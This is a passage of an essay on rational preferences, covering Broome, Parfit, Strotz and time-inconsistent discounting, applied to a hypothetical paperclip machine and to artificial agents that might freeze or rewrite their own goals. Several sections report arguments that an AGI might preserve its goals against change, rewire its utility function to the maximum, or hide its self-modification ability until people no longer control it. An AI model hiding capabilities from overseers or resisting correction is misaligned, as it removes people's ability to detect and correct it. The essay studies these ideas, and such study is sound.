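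This simple version needs a correction for machines that can change how long they last. Suppose a machine's policy is never to oil its press, so the press seizes up after ten days and the machine scores 10. If it oiled the press on day 3, it would lose one point for departing from its policy but could run for all thirty days and score 29, so its actual policy would not be the best one. The correction is to give no points from the first departure onward, so a machine that oils the press on day 3 scores 2.

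The same construction makes the machine in the money pump coherent. If it ranks the history in which it spends ten dollars on a thousand swaps above every other history, then making those swaps gets it what it most prefers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest. This holds even for a robot whose motors run on random numbers, so we can't tell from coherence alone whether a system has goals in the ordinary sense.

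One could try to avoid this result by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The paperclip machine then couldn't prefer a full shelf to an empty one and also prefer the reverse. If it would rather keep its wire than use it up, spending wire to get back to an empty shelf would be a mistake. But many people have reasonable preferences about how a state came about. A runner may prefer winning a race fairly to winning it by taking a shortcut, even if the medal is identical. Anyone who applies the restriction to an AI must also explain why the AI would care only about states. There may be good explanations, such as the way its makers trained it, but they don't come from the theory of coherent preferences.

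The message-length criterion from Yudkowsky's essay on optimization power gives a better reason to ignore Shah's utility function in practice. Writing down the function requires writing down the machine's whole policy, so calling the policy a goal doesn't shorten the description. Shah could agree with this, since he was arguing that the utility function always exists and wasn't recommending it as a description.

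A reply published by AI Impacts is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether we can invent preferences that fit its behaviour. Suppose a machine wants paperclips but shreds them because it is confused. Another machine that wanted to shred paperclips could behave identically, but the first machine would still be confused. This seems right to me about agents in general, but the essayist can't use it, because the essayist identified an AI's preferences with what it tends to bring about. That leaves no separate preferences for the behaviour to conflict with.

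### Broome on what counts as the same outcome

Decision theorists had already met this difficulty in more ordinary cases. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you a choice of two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you politely take a small apple over a big one. Your choices form a cycle, but you aren't being irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving your friend a small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

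Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that philosophers often defend transitivity by describing outcomes in more detail like this. Broome was worried that the defence works too well. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and we include the rejected option in the description of each outcome. Its preferences are now:

- A when B was on offer, over B when A was on offer
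- B when C was on offer, over C when B was on offer
- C when A was on offer, over A when C was on offer

No outcome appears twice, so there is no circle. We can describe the outcomes of any set of choices this way, which means no choices could ever violate transitivity. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

His own example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, whereas turning down Rome has no bearing on his courage. He therefore counts staying at home as a different option depending on which trip he turned down. This makes his ranking transitive, with staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, visiting Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

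Transitivity is an empty requirement unless we limit how outcomes can be redescribed, and Broome offered two ways to do this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about the difference justifies a preference. Under either rule, we have to decide whether Maurice can rationally care about looking like a coward. His preferences are consistent if he can, but if he can't, his two stays at home count equally and his preferences are circular.

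That is a judgement about the content of his preferences, which a Humean can't make because Humeans believe that no preference is irrational on its own. Broome concluded that without such a judgement, the Humean "will have to accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences". Practical preferences are those between options that someone could actually have to choose between. Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer one of his stays at home to the other, but nobody could offer him that choice, because each stay is defined partly by the alternative he turns down. A moderate Humean can therefore keep transitivity only as a rule that no behaviour could break.

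The rule about means and ends has a similar loophole. As Broome states it, the rule applies only if the person has no intrinsic preference between the actions themselves. If the paperclip machine wants paperclips but runs the shredder, it seems to break the rule. But a defender can say that the machine enjoys, or at least wants, shredding on even days, so the rule doesn't apply.

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean view in 1996 by looking at why Maurice has these preferences. He counts Maurice as rational if he cares how staying at home compares with the alternative, and irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular or had noticed and didn't care. Dreier's test was to ask Maurice about choices he could never face, such as between mountaineering and staying at home when Rome was on offer. Mamou objects that people with equally good reasons can fail this test.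 He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, so she might well prefer mountaineering to staying at home, whatever else was on offer, and would then fail the test.

Mamou agrees with Dreier, though, that a Humean can limit redescription without judging what people care about. Decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything that matters to the agent. It doesn't provide that description, so we need a separate theory of how agents represent their choices. On this view, we ask which differences Maurice does care about, not which ones he should.

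I think this answers Broome when we can learn what the agent cares about from something other than its choices. We can ask Maurice about cowardice, notice how he talks about others who stay at home, and catch him if he invents the explanation afterwards. But Broome's argument remains strong against anyone who infers preferences from behaviour alone, including behaviour in imaginary situations, because every choice has its own circumstances, which we can always include in its description.

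The paperclip machine uses wire and electricity to fill an empty shelf on odd days, then uses more electricity to empty it on even days. If a full shelf is the same outcome on every day, the machine prefers full to empty and empty to full, and it is running a money pump on itself. If a full shelf on the 1st is a different outcome from a full shelf on the 2nd, its preferences are coherent. We would readily accept the distinction if a customer came to collect paperclips on odd days. If the machine has no such reason and simply wants full shelves on odd days, under Broome's rules we would ignore the date and call the machine incoherent, while Mamou would have us find out whether the date matters to it. To describe the machine as having strange preferences, we need Mamou's answer or something like it.

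### Hume on what reason can criticise

Hume's own view was more permissive than the moderate one. In the 1740 passage that Mamou quotes, Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or to prefer a lesser good for oneself to a greater one. He thought a desire can be unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgement, and even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable rather than the desire.

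By this standard, the machine with the bad scanner has made a mistake about its paperclips, but a machine that wants paperclips destroyed on even days, and is right about the date and about what its shredder does, has not made a mistake. We may dislike what it does or find it pointless, but we can't call its reasoning bad.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that Humeans make irrational action impossible if they hold both that people always do what they expect to best satisfy their desires and that doing so is rational. The essayist's rule has the same result for machines. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* answers Korsgaard by distinguishing a desire's strength as a lasting disposition from how strongly it moves someone at a particular moment. The woman who turns off her alarm at six may have a strong lasting desire to run, while the desire to stay in bed moves her more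 at that moment. A Humean can then call her action irrational without criticising either desire. A Humean could likewise accept the constrained-agent description of a machine whose lasting desire for paperclips loses its force every other day. But this requires attributing to the machine desires that its behaviour fails to express, which the essayist had hoped to avoid.

### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

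Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected Hume's view that no desire is irrational. He considered the theory that people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, and observed that if Hume were right about desires, this theory would imply that "it could be rational to do anything". Parfit preferred a version of the theory in which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. He thought a composer's wish to write a masterpiece is no less rational than a concern for one's own interests, but suggested that it may be irrational to want to stay down a cave longer than anyone else, or to become notorious by assassinating someone.

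Parfit's best-known example, which Bostrom borrowed, is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes Parfit's description. The man cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way. He doesn't believe that Tuesday pain hurts less, or that somebody else will feel it. Parfit stipulates that the indifference is "a bare fact".

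In an interview, Parfit (1995) argued that this man's preference is irrational because he has a reason not to prefer the agony, which is that it will be much worse, and the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer it. Parfit compared him with ordinary people who postpone an ordeal even though it will be worse later. The delay won't make the ordeal any less painful when it comes, or any less theirs. Most people have some of this bias towards the near future, so if Parfit is right, they have a milder form of the same irrationality.

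It is tempting to describe the man's fault as one of structure. *Examples of Irrational Desires* calls his preference arbitrary and says that it fails to treat like cases alike, so that he would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays too. But his preferences when he plans his week are coherent in the formal sense. Suppose we measure pain on a scale from 0 to 100 and give him the utility function

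U = −(pain on days other than Tuesday)

A pain of 1 on Wednesday then has a utility of −1, and a pain of 100 on Tuesday has a utility of 0. He can rank any two weeks, and his rankings never run in a circle. We can accuse him of treating like cases differently only if we assume that agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday are alike in every way that matters, which he denies. This again raises Broome's question of which differences can justify a preference, and we still can't answer it by looking at structure.

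### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street published a defence of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell, 2009) sets out and responds to. Street began by asking what the man is like on Tuesdays. If he begins to care about his pain when Tuesday starts, as in Parfit's description, he works against himself, booking the operation on Monday and trying to cancel it on Tuesday. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body for a day, so the case raises questions about changing preferences as well as strange ones.

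Street therefore imagined a man, whom Chappell calls Indy, who is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular cycle that leaves him as detached from pain on Tuesdays as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He notices the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way. Street argued that once we imagine him in this much detail, it is no longer obvious that there is anything irrational about him, since he has booked a painful operation for the one day when the pain won't bother him.

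Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that he no longer cared about pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes first, and the day merely coincides with it. He wants to avoid suffering, which is an ordinary preference. In a pure version of Parfit's example, the man's experiences would be the same every day and his preference would be about Tuesday as such.

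To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice. A machine can give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Or it can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible but cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really has the strange preference, and Chappell thinks he now looks as irrational as Parfit said he was.

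This is a good argument against using Indy to make the strange preference look reasonable. It does less to show that the preference is irrational, because Chappell relies at the end on our intuition about a man who chooses the worse suffering. Street could accept that a man who chooses Tuesday is one of the "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her subtitle. He knows all the facts, his preferences fit together, and he would make the same choice again. She can admit that we find him baffling and still ask what mistake he has made. Parfit would answer that the man has ignored the reason that agony gives him. They disagree about whether agony gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it, and the example can't settle that.

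### Comparing the man with the machine

The paperclip machine could resemble either the man with the pure preference or Indy. In a windowless room without a clock, a machine that wants paperclips destroyed on even days will try to find out the date. If we convince it that the 14th is the 15th, it will start the press. A machine like Indy has an internal process that changes every day and alters how it responds to paperclips. It will keep alternating without a calendar, and it might use its own changes to work out the date. It would be a mistake to say this second machine's preference is "about even days", even though both machines behave the same way in an ordinary month.

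Parfit's criticism is also harder to apply to the machine than to the man. Parfit says that agony gives the man a reason to avoid it, and that its falling on a Tuesday gives him no reason to accept it. The machine's preference for shredding on even days may be just as arbitrary about dates, but it isn't obvious what reason the machine is ignoring. A shredded paperclip doesn't suffer, and the machine may have no use for an intact one. If people need the paperclips, they have a reason to want them kept, and perhaps that gives the machine a reason too, but unlike the man's reason, it wouldn't come from the machine's own future.

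A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible every day doesn't do much better by Parfit's standard. Its preference is less arbitrary because it ignores the date, but it still wants paperclips for their own sake, and it's hard to say what reason there is for that. The goal in the constrained-agent description seems sensible to us mostly because people make paperclips to use them, but the machine wants them for no further purpose. A Humean sees nothing irrational in either machine's preference.

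### What "crazy" means

To a Humean, calling a terminal preference crazy means only that it is far from what we expect people to want, and a different species might find our preferences just as crazy. A rational agent can therefore have crazy terminal preferences, and the essayist's rule makes sense as it stands. A moderate Humean will add that the preferences must be coherent, but if Broome is right, this requirement rules out no behaviour unless we know which differences the agent cares about.

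Parfit thinks some crazy preferences are irrational. An agent that has one can't be rational in every respect, so under the essayist's rule we would assume that the machine is rational and then conclude that part of it isn't. We can repair the rule by assuming only that the machine is rational in the thin sense, which allows it to have preferences that it has no reason to have. But then the strange-preference description only moves the irrationality that the observer started with, from how the machine pursues its preferences to the preferences themselves.

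Some people hope that if a preference can be mistaken, as Parfit's view implies, a very intelligent machine might discover the mistake and drop the preference, just as it would drop a false belief. The machine would have to see that the date gives it no reason to shred paperclips, and this would have to change what it wants. The essay *Moral Motivation* gives some support to the idea that beliefs can set goals. Someone can get a destination from the belief that going to the airport is good, but not from the belief that the train is leaving soon. A machine that came to believe that shredding paperclips was worthless might therefore stop.

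But it might also form that belief and carry on. Parfit's own example shows that a person can be irrational in his sense and stay that way, since the man knows everything relevant about Tuesday's pain and still doesn't care. As Bostrom observed, nothing in the example prevents him from planning skilfully to get what he wants. To predict that a capable AI would lose its strange preferences, we would need evidence about how such systems form and revise their preferences, and calling the preferences irrational doesn't provide it.

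The disagreement changes how we should describe an engineer who removes the machine's preference for shredding on even days. If Parfit is right that such preferences can be irrational, she may be correcting an error, as she would by recalibrating the scanner. If Hume is right, the machine wasn't wrong about anything, and she is replacing its preference with one that suits her better.

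## Preferences that change back and forth over time

An engineer who wants to remove the machine's preference for shredding paperclips on even days first has to know when the machine has it. The machine might have the preference all month, or it might lose it every other midnight and regain it a day later. "It wants paperclips on odd days and wants them gone on even days" describes both machines. Both make and shred paperclips on the same days, but they would value a lock on the shredder differently, and only the machine whose preference changes has a motive to stop alternating.

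### Six ways to alternate

A machine with a date-indexed preference has the same preference every day, but that preference is for different things on different dates. On the 1st it already wants paperclips destroyed on the 2nd, much as someone who likes pancakes on Sundays looks forward to them on Saturday.

A machine with a changing preference ranks the same outcomes differently on different days. On the 1st it prefers to have as many paperclips as possible on the shelf at the end of the month, but at midnight it switches to preferring as few as possible. It may or may not foresee such changes. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference also has a changing preference, because on Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, but on Tuesday he does.

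The machine may also want paperclips every day but have a fault that starts the shredder on even days whatever it chooses. Or a coin toss each morning may decide whether it makes or shreds paperclips. Thirty days of perfect alternation, starting with making, would then have a chance of about one in a billion, so the coin toss is a plausible explanation only if the record is less regular. Finally, the machine may have no preferences and alternate because a timer controls it.

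An agent can want different things on different days without conflict. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* uses the term only for a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. Someone who decides on Tuesday not to drink whisky before the weekend, but drinks it on Wednesday, is dynamically inconsistent, like the changing machine. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday is not, like the date-indexed machine, because on Tuesday they had no objection to swimming on Wednesday.

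Let S be the number of paperclips on the shelf at the end. The two preferences are then:

- Date-indexed: U = paperclips made on odd days + paperclips destroyed on even days
- Changing: U = S if today is odd, and U = −S if today is even

The date-indexed formula uses the dates of the events, while the changing formula uses the date on which the machine makes the evaluation.

### The offer of a lock

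In this example, which uses invented numbers, the shelf starts empty. The machine can make 10 paperclips on the odd day and destroy 10 on the even day. On the odd day, a seller offers it a lock that will stop the shredder from running the next day. On the morning of the even day, the seller offers to remove the lock. A price of 10 means something that matters as much to the machine as 10 paperclips.

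The date-indexed machine counts 10 for making and 10 for destroying. The lock would cut its total from 20 to 10, so the machine refuses the lock.

On the odd day, the changing machine wants a full shelf. If it foresees that it will want to shred tomorrow, it expects to end with 10 paperclips if it buys the lock and none if it doesn't, so it will pay up to 10 for the lock. If it doesn't foresee the change, it expects to leave the paperclips alone tomorrow and sees no need for a lock. On the even day, it wants an empty shelf, so if the lock is in place, it will pay up to 10 to have it removed.

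On both days, a machine that wants paperclips and knows about its fault prefers to have the lock. If the shredder has only a half chance of starting, the lock saves 5 paperclips on average, so it is worth 5 paperclips to the machine. The seller's actions have no effect on the timer.

| Machine | Odd day: the seller offers the lock | Even day: the lock is on and the seller offers to remove it |
|---|---|---|
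| Date-indexed preference | Refuses, because the lock would cost it 10 | Pays up to 10 for removal |
| Changing preference, foreseen | Pays up to 10 | Pays up to 10 for removal |
| Changing preference, unforeseen | Sees no need for the lock | Pays up to 10 for removal |
| Steady preference, known fault on even days | Pays up to 10 | Refuses, because removal would cost it 10 |
| Steady preference, shredder starts by chance half the time | Pays up to 5 | Refuses, because removal would cost it 5 |
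| Timer | Ignores the offer | Ignores the offer |

An observer needs both days to tell all six machines apart. On the odd day, a machine that foresees its change of preference is as willing to buy the lock as a machine that knows about its fault. A machine that hasn't discovered its fault sees no need for a lock, so it gives the same answer as a machine that doesn't foresee its change. On the even day, the observer can't distinguish the changing machines from the date-indexed one.

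### Strotz on plans that people abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. He imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time. Written for separate days, the value of a plan as the person sees it today is

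V = Σ λ(t − today) × u(t)

Here u(t) is the satisfaction the plan gives on date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. Strotz pointed out that a date can matter in two ways. The pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September may count for more because that is his birthday, which affects u, or because the day is close, which affects λ. Only λ changes as the day approaches. Dates affect the date-indexed machine's preferences only through u, so its plans stay the same.

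Moving the present date forward shifts λ, so the plan that was best on Monday may not be best on Tuesday. Strotz showed that people reliably confirm their earlier plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ, which he called the harmony case. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who decided in 1956 how to divide consumption between those years still agrees with that decision in 1957.

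The changing paperclip machine switches from S to −S overnight, a more extreme change than those Strotz analysed, but his test for consistency still applies. A plan stays best if the later valuation is a positive multiple of the earlier one. In the paperclip machine the multiple is −1, which reverses every ranking.

People who don't notice that they are inconsistent keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz called them spendthrifts, because they resolve to start saving next month and make the same resolution again when next month comes. A machine that doesn't foresee that its preferences will change is naive in the same way. Every odd day it fills the shelf with paperclips and expects them to stay there.

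People who do notice can precommit by removing their own future options or arranging a penalty for misbehaving. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus telling his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Strotz chose to receive his own annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He expected people to regret such commitments later and try to escape them, since otherwise the commitments would have had no purpose.

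Odysseus's method works only if the crew ignore his later orders. If the lock seller will also remove the lock for a fee, a machine that foresees both this offer and its own change of preference will pay nothing for the lock. If it foresees only the change of preference, a seller who charges 9 for the lock and 9 to remove it can take 18 from the machine every two days and leave the shelf empty.

When precommitment isn't possible, Strotz's other strategy is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will follow. This could make the paperclip machine stop alternating. Suppose the wire for 10 paperclips costs the machine as much as one paperclip is worth to it. Without a lock, if it makes the paperclips on an odd day, it will shred them the next day and will have wasted the wire. If it foresees this, it leaves the press off on the odd day and has nothing to shred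 on the even day. A month of steady making and shredding is therefore some evidence against the hypothesis that the machine's preferences change and it foresees the change, unless the wire costs it nothing or it has another reason to run the press.

Strotz thought most people start out discounting inconsistently and that parents and social pressure train them to be thrifty. In some people the training changes their tastes, and they no longer want to precommit. Others keep their old tastes but learn to plan consistently in spite of them. They still precommit when they can, and they sometimes lapse into splurges or binges. Both groups may save steadily for years, but only those who kept their old tastes will pay to have their savings locked up.

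### Hyperbolic discounting

Economists usually represent a bias towards the near future with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt). *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the resulting discount rate as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the reward gets further away. If k is 1, the rate is 1 for a reward due now, 0.5 for one due tomorrow and 0.1 for one due in nine days. A one-day delay therefore matters much more when the reward is close than when it is distant. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people say they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse this preference when offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow.

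*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with k = 1. An agent will have to choose on Tuesday between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Value on Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent hopes it will wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. An agent that halved the value of a reward for each day of delay would never change its mind. It would value the 16 and the 30 at 8 and 7.5 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it would prefer the 16 on both days.

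The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the reversal with two crossing curves, one for the value of a small early reward and one for the value of a larger later reward. Each value rises as the reward's date gets closer, and the small reward's value overtakes the larger one's when the small reward is near enough. The entry describes someone who always plans to save for a decent retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence.

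A hyperbolic discounter reverses its preference once for each choice, while the changing paperclip machine reverses every midnight. But if someone made the discounter the same offer every week, it would want to wait each Monday and take the 16 each Tuesday, so its preference would keep going back and forth. Its program follows the same formula every day and has no part that changes on Tuesdays. The formula includes the number of days until each payment, so the agent ranks the same two payments differently on different days.

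Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent can be rational by economists' standards, since its preferences at any one time can be complete and transitive, and it can act on them. They think one agent can want different things on different days without being irrational, just as two people can want different things. They also argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument has the same weakness as Manheim's count of incoherent preferences. Constant discounting may be rare among all possible formulas but common among those that programmers or training produce.

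### Artificial agents that discount by age

Lattimore and Hutter studied artificial agents that act in separate time steps, possibly for ever. Strotz's discount weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age, since people, for example, may become less short-sighted as they get older. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. They proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each day k, there is a number α such that

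d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which uses this theory in a working program, specifies that the multiple must be positive. The agent that halves values passes the test. Its weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/4 on Monday and 1 and 1/2 on Tuesday, so α is 2. The hyperbolic agent fails because its weights go from 1/2 and 1/3 to 1 and 1/2, and multiplying both weights in the first pair by the same number can't produce the second.

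The theorem implies that an agent can give calendar dates any weights and still be consistent over time, provided it uses the same weights every day. For example, it could give every odd day a weight of 1 and every even day a weight of 0. Its plans would look eccentric, but it would never abandon them. This supports the distinction between the date-indexed machine and the changing one.

Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards at the present step or the next one. It can collect a single payment, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it prefers to wait for 2/3, at the second it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever. By contrast, an agent that multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay plans from the start to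 collect 3/4 at the third step, and does so. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, do only limited damage.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In one example, the agent can take a payment now that it values at 8, or continue. If it continues, its next self will choose between two sequences of rewards, which the present self values at 9 and 5. The next self weights the rewards differently and values the same sequences at 6 and 9, so it will choose the second. The present self values that sequence at only 5, so it should take the payment. It would pay up to 1 for a lock that forced its next self to choose the first sequence, which it values at 9.

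The same method gives an odd result for the agent that waits for ever. Lattimore and Hutter look for a policy that no single self would want to depart from, given what all the others will do, and find exactly two. One policy is to collect on odd steps and wait on even ones, and the other is the reverse. A self waits when the next self will collect a larger payment. It collects when the next self would wait, because waiting too would leave it with nothing within its short horizon. So an agent's policy can treat odd and even steps differently even though its preferences don't distinguish between them. The alternation wouldn't show in the agent's behaviour, because the agent collects its only payment at the first or second step, which effectively ends the game. It appears only in the full policy, which also covers steps that the agent never reaches with the payment still available.

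Lattimore and Hutter think an agent could reasonably follow such a policy. In this example the first self moves first, so it can choose between the two policies. It does best to wait, because the payment at the second step is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Other cases may have several such policies that are worth different amounts to different selves, and Lattimore and Hutter say researchers have done surprisingly little work on how the selves would settle on one. They see this as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

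### Whether the agent would freeze its goals

An artificial agent might be able to rewrite its own goals instead of buying a lock. Suppose the changing machine gets this ability on the 1st of a thirty-day month and can make 10 paperclips on each odd day. If it does nothing, it will shred each batch the next day and end the month with none. If it makes its present preference permanent, it will end with 150. It has the same reason to do this as it had to buy the lock, but much more to gain.

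The date-indexed machine, by contrast, has reason to keep its schedule. By its own measure, the schedule is worth 300, with 150 from making paperclips and 150 from destroying them. If it turned itself into a machine that only makes paperclips, it would lose half of that. So it will, for example, keep the shredder in good repair and refuse any change that would make it want paperclips every day. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it would build only successors that think like it in that respect. His example is an agent that values only paperclips and so builds only other agents that value only paperclips. The date-indexed preference is odd, but it is stable in the same way.

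*Closest stable alternative preferences*, a 2015 online essay, expresses more doubt that such a preference would last. It lists time-dependent preferences among the "odd" utilities that may make an agent less likely to survive. A machine that spends half its time destroying its own products may lose out to competitors that don't. This would select against such machines in a population, but it wouldn't give any one machine a reason to want something else, unless it needed to survive to keep to its schedule.

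Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve their final goals goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned it into theorems about three kinds of agent:

- A "realistic" agent predicts how changing itself would alter its later actions, and judges the results by its present utility function. It makes no change that would lead it to act worse by that standard.
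- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if it would go on acting as it does now. It is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident.
- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to give itself a utility function that awards full marks to everything.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent sets its utility permanently to the maximum and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it predicts that changing it would lead to fewer wins.

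These theorems are about changes that an agent makes to itself, and the paperclip machine doesn't choose its change of preference at midnight, but the same reasoning applies. A realistic machine will try to stop the change for the same reason that it wouldn't choose it. An ignorant machine won't see the change coming, so it will do nothing. A hedonistic machine won't mind the change, but it will stop alternating once it can rewrite itself freely, because it will prefer a utility function that any outcome satisfies to one that requires a full shelf or an empty one.

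Miller and Yampolskiy show how a hyperbolic agent could freeze its preferences. On Monday it replaces the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the replacement. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent values the 16 at 16 × 1/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30 × 1/3 = 10. These are the same values as on Monday, so the agent now waits for the 30. The new formula ties each weight to a calendar date, so the frozen preferences are date-indexed.

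### Why the alternation might continue

According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an agent that understands how its code affects the world will want its preferences to stay the same, but it may not know which changes to itself would achieve this. A machine whose preferences keep changing might therefore leave its own code alone, because editing it could make things worse.

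Miller and Yampolskiy give other reasons why an AGI might leave inconsistent preferences in place. Its makers may have blocked it from changing them. It may dislike altering itself, or decide that the change isn't worth the interruption. It may also wait until people no longer control it, to hide its ability to rewrite itself. If they are right about this last motive, the fact that a closely supervised machine keeps alternating between preferences is weak evidence that it can't stop.

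The agent may also control its future self in other ways, for example by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. A weakened self might decide that following its predecessor's plan is safer than making its own. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this is dangerous because the weakened self may make poor decisions. They add that it fails if there are too many possible situations for the earlier self to leave instructions for each one.

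But if the odd-day machine can sabotage the even-day machine, the even-day machine can do the same. On the 1st the machine locks the shredder and hides the key, and on the 2nd it forces the lock and dismantles the press. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate. The brother in charge can tie up the money in a trust or spend heavily on his favourites before his turn ends. If he does neither, the next brother will decide what to do with what is left.

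Whether one self can undo another's work depends on what the earlier self changed. A lock on the shredder leaves the even-day preference intact, so the machine will try to remove the lock when that preference returns. If the machine instead succeeds in rewriting the preference, it will still want paperclips on the 2nd and have no wish to reverse the change. But if a timed program overwrites the machine's goal every midnight, a goal changed on the 1st will be lost that night, and the machine has to find and disable the program. If that takes thirty-six hours, the machine will want something else before it finishes, and on the 2nd it can undo whatever it has done so far.

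If the machine can finish rewriting itself in time, its final goal depends on when it first gets the chance. Of two otherwise identical machines, one that gains the ability on the 1st will want paperclips for ever, and one that gains it on the 2nd will want them gone for ever. The machine might even freeze its preferences by stopping the clock just before midnight. A date-indexed machine would gain nothing by doing this, since it cares about real dates and would only lose track of them.

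The two selves might also compromise if undoing each other's work wastes enough of their resources. *Closest stable alternative preferences* suggests asking what stable preferences an unstable agent would end up with, and warns that they may not be the ones it started with. The odd-day and even-day machines might agree to leave five paperclips on the shelf and save the wire. The agreement would last only if neither machine had a reason to break it on its turn, which is the condition Lattimore and Hutter place on their policies.

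### Agents that accept their own change

All of this assumes that the machine objects today to what it will want tomorrow. Miller and Yampolskiy think it must, by definition, because a utility function includes everything an agent cares about. If the machine found tomorrow's different choices acceptable, they argue, it would already have tomorrow's preferences today.

This leaves out agents that give some weight to what their later selves will want. Suppose that on the odd day the machine values the final stock, but also cares about tomorrow's satisfaction with a weight of w. A lock leaves 10 paperclips on the shelf, which is worth 10 to it now and −10 to it tomorrow. The most it will pay for the lock is therefore

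10 − 10w = 10 × (1 − w)

If w is 0, this is the foreseeing machine in the table. The machine will pay up to 5 if w is 0.5, and nothing if w is 1. It can care about tomorrow's preference without adopting it, just as a parent can pay for a child's violin lessons without liking the violin. This makes the lock test harder to interpret, because a machine that refuses to pay may not foresee its change, or may foresee it and not mind.

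People often accept changes in what they want. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of someone who at first drives to a shop just for groceries, grows fond of the route after a hundred trips and would miss it after moving away. People have also come to care about others whose suffering once meant nothing to them, and few wish they had prevented the change. The essay argues that AI systems would not revise their goals in the direction people hope for, because they would judge any revision by their existing preferences. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see that wanting this leads to such cheesecakes, and would be content with its goal.

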